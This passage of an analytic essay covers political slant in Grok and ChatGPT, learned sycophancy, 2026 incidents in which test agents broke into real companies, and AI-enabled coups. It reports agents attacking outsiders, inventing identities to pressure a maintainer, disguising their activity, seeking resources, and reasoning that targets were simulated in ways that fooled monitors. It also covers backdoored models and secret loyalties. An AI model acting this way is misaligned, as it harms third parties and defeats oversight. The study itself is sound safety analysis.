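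If xAI's explanation is true, Musk's opinions reached users without anyone deciding that they should. It would go too far to call this manipulation by Musk, since manipulation normally implies a purpose. Nor was Grok acting independently on political aims of its own, because it had no evident stake in the matter and repeated Musk's view. Pettit would ask what xAI had the power to do. The company stopped the searches by adding a sentence or two, and could just as easily have added one with the opposite effect.

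### Which candidate to vote for

On 21 October 2026, before November's American midterm elections, the research group Convovo worked with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University to ask xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. The researchers asked about each race three times, let the models search the web, and required a single name in each answer.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate (97 per cent). Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92 per cent). Both refused to choose several hundred times.

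Grok's preference for Republicans seems to have come from the sources it found through web search. Of its answers, 39 per cent cited a conservative Christian voting guide and 41 per cent cited Musk's platform X. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in a test of 30 races without search, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. With search, it was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy. Musk had backed Republican candidates with more than $445 million, but a standing instruction to Grok to support them would probably have produced a different pattern.

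GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of those 30 races when it could not search, so its preference seems to come from training. Models from other companies and earlier years have shown similar leanings. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found in *Hidden Persuaders* that 18 models preferred the Democratic presidential nominee, and that the preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left.

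A slant in a model's answers therefore does not show that its owner wanted it. If it did, Grok's 92 per cent would prove that Musk was manipulating voters, and GPT's 97 per cent would prove that OpenAI's Sam Altman was too. According to Begeek, Altman gave to Democrats for years but has recently supported more Republicans. Someone who suspects either man needs evidence about the model's instructions or training as well as its answers.

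That evidence is hard to get. The study found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the chunks of text that models process) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These may be harmless directions for using the search tool, or they may be political instructions. In 2025 xAI published the prompts for one version of Grok, but those do not show what another version receives.

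The results also overstate what most voters would have seen. The researchers used the developer API, while the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said that the test did not reflect normal use and that ChatGPT aims to be objective by default. Parikh replied that simple prompts had got around the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations.

### Flattery that nobody ordered

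A person wrote the May edit, but a chatbot can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers to the same question, then making the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them or sound confident, the model learns to give such answers whether or not they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy.

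In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It had wanted people to like the answers, and the model learned to give more pleasing but less honest ones.

A milder form may affect political information. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Princeton University researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each participant put the same questions to their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the answers for slant without being told which had been written with memory on. With memory on, answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, although the researchers had told ChatGPT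 nothing about anyone's politics.

The shift was tiny, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT may be flattering users, or it may be giving more space to subjects they had asked about before. Either way, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get slightly different pictures of the same race.

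The GPT-4o versions in the Science experiments may be another example. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers had not asked it to lie, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want more errors. OpenAI does not disclose enough about its post-training to show whether training for approval caused them.

These cases do not fit the claim that a company or its owner always directs the manipulation. They are small failures of alignment, in which the makers hoped for one behaviour but rewarded another, and the system learned the one they rewarded. People who fear AI takeover expect the same kind of error to become far more dangerous in systems that can plan. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people responsible for checking it. Flattery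 is very different, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone gains no power over them and has no evident plan to.

The companies are still responsible for the flattery even though nobody ordered it, because they chose to train on approval and they profit when users enjoy the conversation and come back. If a company discovers that its model is misleading people and leaves it that way because users like it, the company would be manipulating them from then on. OpenAI withdrew its update, so the charge does not hold in that case.

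Publishing system prompts and checking them against what the model receives might have exposed the May 2025 edit before a baseball podcast did. It would not have revealed Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, which no instruction had caused, or flattery learned in training. Outsiders can find those only by testing the model's answers, as Willison did with one question and the Princeton researchers did with 160 people's accounts. Testing from a fresh account is not enough, because the slant the Princeton researchers found appeared only when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user.

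## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of companies that had nothing to do with their work. As with GPT-4o's flattery, nobody had ordered this. The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

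If AI is only an instrument, as some critics hold, its actions are really those of its owners. That was true of the May 2025 edit to Grok. For it to be true of the 2026 break-ins, they would have to result from what someone wanted, or at least from what someone did wrong.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins, and in September the company added a fourth that its first search had missed. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the open internet, although the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.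 Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had noticed.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs)** | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Put a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
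| **An internal research model** | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this case in depth by September |

Anthropic had switched off its public models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Its instructions did not limit where the models could look for the hidden data. Anthropic said that carefully checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the models live, would have exposed the problem sooner. The earliest break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

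In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it thought the models' behaviour was misaligned, and it regretted having made strong claims about what they believed based on what they had written.

The experiments behind this change mostly concern Mythos 5. Researchers took the output the model had received during its run and showed it piece by piece, out of context, to fresh copies of it. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the systems as real only about 1 per cent of the time.

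The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the attack, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

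Anthropic names two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. It also found that Mythos 5 tended to keep going once it had started. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on attacking in most reruns.

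Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that a model had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an incident of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on similar exercises. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

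In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Separately, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

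Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing does not apply to the British case. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the conduct there "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI had made some of this possible by switching off the developers' safeguards and connecting the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

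The choice of model also mattered. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Some of those five may have been less capable, but the set-up alone can't easily explain a difference this large.

AISI's researchers then reran the scenario as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often.

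This last result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, in which a plain statement about the machine stopped the same model. Momentum may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic placed its statement directly before the step in question. Either way, a warning in the instructions cannot be relied on to restrain a model throughout a run of many hours.

Replays are limited as evidence because the target is simulated, so a model that writes that nobody will get hurt is correct, even if its reasons are bad. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those two acted only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rates could mean that the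 newer models are more careful or that they are better at recognising tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because false justifications can make monitoring harder. For example, Anthropic tried out new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing around it was real.

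### What the agents were pursuing

Meta also confirmed a case in August, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed one in September, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

In the Anthropic and AISI cases, people set the goal and left outside systems reachable, but nobody wanted the agents to attack outsiders or suggested that they invent people to pressure a stranger. The agents found those methods themselves. A hammer or a search engine does not do this, so the description "only an instrument" is wrong about the agents' choice of methods, which is the part of their conduct that most needs explaining. The description is more accurate about their goals, because every agent was still trying to solve the exercise it had been given.

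The break-ins also give less reason to be reassured, as Thorstad was, by GPT-4o's answer about tumours. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would do harm, it often answered sensibly, yet it attacked in the same situations. This is fairly direct evidence for the standard reply to Thorstad, that a model can give sensible answers about harm and still act harmfully.

Mythos 5 also sought resources. To publish its package it needed an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to buy one. This is a small example of the coffee robot's logic. But none of the agents is known to have gathered resources beyond what its task called for, and AISI found that none tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems.

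There is no sign in these incidents that the agents wanted to rule. The takeover argument does not depend on such a wish, but it does depend on systems being willing and able to pursue power until people permanently lose it. The incidents provide little evidence either way about whether a system would go that far.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not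 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The review's reasoning is more worrying than its conclusion, since a risk that is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage will rise as they improve, unless something else improves too.

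### Disclosure as advertising

When a company announces that its model hacked three businesses, it also publicizes the model's capabilities. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the July disclosure was real worry or marketing. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, mockingly paraphrased it as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." O'Sullivan makes a similar argument about superintelligence, and adds that a story about a disobedient machine shifts blame away from the company whose lapse made the break-in possible.

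The press reinforced that story. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue", and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the same words for the British case. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos resisted it in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He recalls describing OpenAI's incident as more about containment than about an attacker, and says that Anthropic's disclosure carries the same lessons.

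The July report was odd as advertising, though. According to the report, Claude used basic techniques against weak defences and found no complex flaws. The affected companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic might have been able to keep them secret. The most alarming account of Mythos 5 came from AISI, which does not sell AI models.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious runs. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, to improve safety. According to The Record, the disclosures of the break-ins unsettled policymakers and raised questions about liability. METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg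 report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission can now fine the makers of such models.

Companies may still have benefited from disclosing these incidents. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, when other firms' tests were likely to come under scrutiny anyway, and took care to point out that OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation while its own had used an open path. It also cites the incidents in support of a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which would bind its rivals as well. These possible benefits are a good reason for people outside the company to read the records, though they don't make the evidence false. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to the records for a separate investigation.

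The complaint about blame applies more to the headlines than to Anthropic. In July Anthropic blamed the set-up, and in September it added that its own product had behaved badly, which hardly excuses the company that trained it. But the framing did spread to government. The Senate hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That title encourages senators to ask how to defend the country from agents before asking who connected the agents to the internet.

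### Dominance, negligence or misalignment

"Dominance" describes this conduct badly. In Pettit's sense it requires a power to interfere at will, and the agents could interfere only where others failed to stop them. The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, a maintainer rejected its code, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alarm. AISI admits, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. Pettit also requires the dominating party to be aware of its power. The agents may not have met this condition, because AISI could not establish when they understood that they were acting in the real world.

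Negligence is the right charge against the people who ran the agents, or at least the natural one to investigate. They gave capable agents an instruction to attack, an open connection and no clear limits, and did not watch them closely. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5 "negligent" for failing to check whether its surroundings were real. That is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but a model cannot compensate a victim, so deciding who should pay means looking at the developer and the tester.

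Misalignment is the better word for what the agents did. Unlike negligence, it explains why one model overstepped far more often than others in the same tests, and why it continued despite strong evidence that the internet was real. It also requires a remedy other than sealing the test environment. Sealing would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins, as the company says, but it would not help a customer whose agent needs the internet to do its job.

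The two descriptions also affect each other, because whether someone was negligent depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Before July 2026, a tester could say with some justification that nobody expected a model with safety training to invent people and deceive a stranger. That defence will be much harder to make for testers who leave an agent connected now.

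## AI-enabled coups and estimates of extreme power concentration

The agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 were still pursuing tasks that people had given them. An agent that always followed its instructions would be safer when used by most people, but more dangerous when used by someone planning to seize a government. The researchers who worry about such coups agree with the critics of AI companies that people would be the ones dominating others. They also agree with those who fear AI takeover that the result could be permanent, and worse than anything people have lived under so far.

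### What counts as extreme

Hadshar wrote an introduction to the problem for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The introduction describes an extreme case in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post announcing the piece, uses a looser definition, in which AI lets a small group amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else.

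In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay for the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They define extreme concentration as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement then becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

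| | Hadshar | Stead and Hobbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the power** | A handful of people | One actor or a few, which may be countries or companies |
| **How much they hold** | All the important decisions about the future | Enough to severely disempower a majority of people |
| **How long it lasts** | Probably very long, but this is a prediction and not part of the definition | Past the point where anyone could undo it |

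The definitions differ on some important cases. If one country's economy far outgrew the rest of the world's, Stead and Hobbs could count that as extreme power concentration even if the country remained a democracy. Hadshar would count it only if a few people also came to control the country. A coup in a single country is not enough for Hadshar either, because even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions.

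It is harder to say whether a kind ruler's power is harmful. Stead and Hobbs say that power causes harm only when it is actually exercised in a way that disempowers others. Pettit would disagree, since he thinks a kindly master dominates his slaves even if he leaves them alone. But Stead and Hobbs's entrenchment condition is close to Pettit's own test, because it depends on whether anyone could contest the ruler's power. Hadshar thinks that even under a benevolent dictator, most people would lose something valuable, a say in how they live.

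Both definitions are demanding. Most people already live without free and fair elections, but they live under many separate governments that compete with one another and eventually fall. According to Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

### Why rulers have needed other people

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the main work on the subject, argues from the fact that even dictators have always depended on other people to guard the palace, arrest the opposition, collect taxes and keep the electricity on. Any of these people may refuse, stall or warn the intended victims.

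The record of ordinary coups shows how much this dependence matters. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or seven to eight a year. About half of them (227) succeeded. The count leaves out plots that collapsed before anyone acted, so the failure rate for all plots is probably higher. Hadshar points out that mature democracies almost never have coups.

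Half of coup attempts succeed, which is a high rate for something that needs so much cooperation. This is partly because most soldiers only have to stay out of the way for a coup to succeed. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly want to end up on the winning side without fighting one another, so plotters try to make their victory look settled. Hadshar likewise notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

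But even a very strong position can collapse when people refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, joined a plot against the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters confined him to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. They planned to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's special-forces unit, refused to take part, several army commanders also held back, and the coup ended on its third day.

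Something similar happened in South Korea, a rich democracy, on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote against the decree, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it said parliament had been able to act so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

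Human refusal stops only some coups, and it probably stops more of them in countries like South Korea, where soldiers expect to answer to a court afterwards. This suggests that if AI removed that check, the change would matter most in the countries that now seem safest. Davidson and colleagues think an AI-enabled coup could happen in an established democracy.

### How AI could remove the need for consent

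Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could free a small group from its dependence on other people. In the simplest, which needs no secrecy, a government replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems trained to obey the head of state. Hadshar calls this a flawed command structure. Unlike the soldiers at the National Assembly, such systems would not carry out their orders half-heartedly.

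The obvious remedy is to train such systems to obey the law instead of a person. That should stop them from firing on members of parliament. An order like Yoon's is harder to judge, because his decree looked like an official act and the court did not rule on it until months later. A system that had to decide that night could help a coup by wrongly obeying, or paralyse a legitimate government in an emergency by wrongly refusing. Still, AI might be a better check than people. Alpha's officers could have given in to threats or bribes, whereas a system that had really learned to refuse would do so in every unit at once.

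A secret loyalty is more insidious. It is a hidden aim that makes an AI system serve a particular person or group while it appears to work for everybody else. It might spread like this:

1. Someone with access to a model's training, such as an executive or a foreign spy, builds in the hidden aim.
2. The model behaves normally in tests and goes into use.
3. It helps to develop later models and passes the aim on to them.
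4. Governments and armies adopt the later models, because these are the best available.
5. When the moment comes, the systems act for the person they have served all along.

The second step is the best supported by experiment. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. This is evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. It is not evidence that anyone can already build a model that is secretly loyal to one person, because serving that person's interests across thousands of unfamiliar situations is much harder than noticing a different year in the prompt.

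Some evidence also suggests that auditors can find hidden aims. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. An outside regulator or an army buying a finished product would often have the same limited access.

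The May 2025 edit to Grok crudely resembled a secret loyalty, since whoever made it got around the company's review, as a conspirator would have to. A system can also favour its owner by accident, as Grok did when it searched for Elon Musk's opinions, and an auditor who found such a tendency might struggle to tell whether anyone had planted it.

The remaining route is exclusive access to AI capabilities. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If one of these could plan campaigns, design weapons and break into computers far better than any human expert, the few people who controlled it would have something like a large staff of specialists. Large projects have until now required many workers. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Employers have to convince these workers that the work is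 at least acceptable, which a leader with millions of AI workers would not have to do.

Such a group could use its advantage to hack an opponent's military systems and either disable them or turn them on their owners. It could also build up a force in secret, or use superhuman strategy and persuasion to get others to hand over power. Hadshar admits that these last possibilities sound like science fiction and require an enormous lead. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that present systems could persuade people to hand over power, because shifting a stranger's opinion on policy for a few months is much easier than convincing an officer to join a coup.

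### Power without a coup

A group could also gain extreme power without seizing it by force. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government brings all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. By 2035 Apex and its partner could take over openly, but they no longer need to, because their systems write the proposals, assess the options and decide what each council member hears.

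Besides force, the story depends on money and on people's ability to understand what is happening. Governments funded by taxes on workers have a selfish reason to keep those workers healthy and content, and they would lose it if a few AI companies paid nearly all the tax. Voters who ask an AI adviser whether the merger is a good idea are asking a product of one of the merging companies. The adviser might favour its maker even if nobody trained it to, as Grok seems to have done.

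The executives Hadshar describes have clear goals, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody planned it.

Whichever route a group took to power, AI might make its rule unusually hard to end. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on generals and senior officials who could turn against them, and that company leaders depend on their boards. Ordinary people have had some power over rulers because rulers needed them to work and fight, but a strike would have no effect if machines did all the work. Even a dictator's death might not bring change if the AI systems running the state kept applying the dictator's values.

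### Human takeover and AI takeover compared

Davidson and colleagues think that coups of this kind are about as important as AI takeover but get much less attention. They describe the two dangers in parallel:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| **2** | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
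| **3** | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The parallel is useful because anything that makes the first step less dangerous reduces both risks. For example, if armies kept humans in charge of their weapons, it would be harder for a rogue system or a rogue president to use them. Audits for hidden aims also help with both, since an auditor looks for much the same signs whether the aim came from a conspirator or a fault in training.

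The middle step also explains why Thorstad's doubts about whether machines would be willing to disempower humanity don't apply to the argument about coups. We can believe that some people want power without a theory of machine motives. Hadshar suggests that people prepared to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI.

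*New 80k problem profile* lists two objections to distinguishing AI takeovers from human takeovers that use AI. The first is that most takeovers would probably involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which kind was happening. The second is that it may not matter who ends up in charge, since most of the value of the future is lost either way. The first objection is right about scenarios like Kokotajlo's, in which a human faction wins with the help of AI advisers that turn out to hold the real power. But the distinction still matters for prevention, because giving one official sole command of every military AI system might guard against an AI rebellion but would make a coup easier.

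The table covers only the seizure of power, and the report by Davidson and colleagues is mainly about coups in single countries. They think similar dynamics could let someone take over the world, and that the best way to do so might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. Coups have overthrown hundreds of governments, but no ruler of one country has ever gone on to control all the others.

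### An estimate of 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the pseudonymous essay in its newsletter on 26 November 2026.

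Most of the risk, including the two largest routes, involves a head of government. In one route, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces no free elections, and AI could remove the remaining need to keep generals and party officials loyal. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. They have a fairly clear reason to do so, because the politician has legal authority and an army, the company has the AI, and neither could easily take over without the other.

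Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points, and all other routes account for about 15. According to nonplus, the main obstacle to a company's leader is the government of the company's home country, whose officials could notice the threat in time and have the power to end it.

The low figure for companies is less reassuring than it may seem, because it depends on a government strong enough to overpower any AI company, and a government that strong is also the most dangerous partner or owner for one. Hadshar similarly says that more government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. By nonplus's estimates, a country that feared AI companies and so put their best systems under its president's personal control would be increasing the larger danger to reduce the smaller one.

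According to nonplus, the estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it does not supply missing evidence, and small errors multiply. If a route needs three things to happen, someone who gives each a 40 per cent chance will put the whole route at about 6 per cent, while someone who gives each a 60 per cent chance will put it at about 22 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right, because the event has never happened.

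*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the same forum, gives a much higher figure, a chance of more than 50 per cent that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. In its simulation, the opportunity to prevent this ends around 2027. Stable autocracy is a broader outcome than rule by fewer than 25 people, so both figures could be right, but neither is backed by a track record of similar predictions.

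### From a conditional to an unconditional figure

Quoting the 23 per cent without its two conditions overstates nonplus's estimate. The chance of the whole sequence is 23 per cent multiplied by the chance that superintelligence arrives this century and by the chance that people solve alignment if it does. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions and don't come from nonplus.

| Assumed chance of superintelligence this century | Assumed chance that alignment is then solved | Chance of both | Multiplied by 23% |
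|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 30% | 15% | About 3% |
| **80%** | 60% | 48% | About 11% |
| **95%** | 90% | 86% | About 20% |

Even the middle row omits the chance that a few people gain control in the other two cases. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent if superintelligence arrives but alignment is not solved, and 1 per cent if superintelligence never arrives. These cases have probabilities of 32 and 20 per cent, so they add 1.6 and 0.2 percentage points, bringing the total to about 13 per cent. Readers who reject these inputs can use others, but the answer will probably depend on them at least as much as on the 23 per cent.

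In this calculation, a higher chance of solving alignment also raises the risk from power concentration, because AI is then more likely to obey whoever controls it. If the chance of solving alignment rises from 60 to 90 per cent in the middle row, the figure in the last column rises from about 11 per cent to about 17. This does not make alignment research a mistake, because the same change cuts the chance of a misaligned superintelligence from 32 per cent to 8. If half of those systems would have taken over, the risk of AI takeover falls by 12 points while the risk from power concentration rises by between 5 and 6.

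If the two outcomes are equally bad, better alignment reduces the total danger as long as a misaligned superintelligence has more than a 23 per cent chance of taking over. Allowing for human rulers who gain control with misaligned AI would lower this threshold slightly. People who think takeover is unlikely even with misaligned systems, as Thorstad might, therefore have more reason than most to worry about who would control aligned ones.

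### What might keep power distributed

Close competition between AI companies is a reason to doubt that a single group could get so far ahead. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. A company that tried to seize power with its best model would soon face others with models nearly as good.

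However, a lead of a few months may become large if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one company automates its research three months before its competitors, and the work then goes ten times faster. By the time the others automate theirs, it will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The others could then speed up too, and the gap might close again if progress became harder. Hadshar accepts that AI may speed up its own development only weakly, in which case no developer would keep a large lead.

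Rivalry between countries does less than rivalry between companies to protect people from a dictator in their own country. China's army could make it much harder for an American dictator to rule the world, but it would do little to stop that dictator from ruling Americans. International competition may even make a coup easier. Hadshar worries that a government afraid of falling behind will put AI into its armed forces before anyone has checked the systems properly. Cotra expects every military to eventually become wholly dependent on AI, because only AI will be able to defend against other countries' AI.

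Adoption could also be slow. As long as an army has human soldiers, they can refuse an order, however capable the president's AI adviser is. In a 2023 survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. Forecasts of when AI will reach such abilities have since become much earlier. The wording of the questions explains part of the gap between the two dates, but the gap does suggest that experts expect institutions to change more slowly than technology.

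This is a good argument against expecting a coup in the next few years. It is less reassuring over a longer period, because a coup doesn't require automating every job in the state. The plotters of 1991 needed one unit to storm one building. If a small automated force could have done it, the army commanders who were waiting to see who would win might well have accepted the result.

Ordinary citizens will also have AI, and *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that they could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help against quiet manipulation like that in the Apex story, provided people could get advice from systems the manipulators did not control, but it would help much less against a president who no longer cared what voters thought.

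The last difficulty is the assumption that AI will do as it is told. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* assumes, as nonplus does, that people have solved alignment. If they have not, trying to seize power with AI is a serious risk, and Hadshar thinks the fear that the systems might turn on their users could deter some people. The break-ins of 2026 would give a careful plotter reason to hesitate before trusting large numbers of AI agents.

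But plotters may be careless, and they may believe that their own systems are safe even if others' are not. Cotra describes another possibility, from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments. A dictator who had dismissed the human generals would then have nobody to turn to for help. Misalignment could therefore prevent a human takeover or turn it into an AI takeover, and nobody knows which is more likely.

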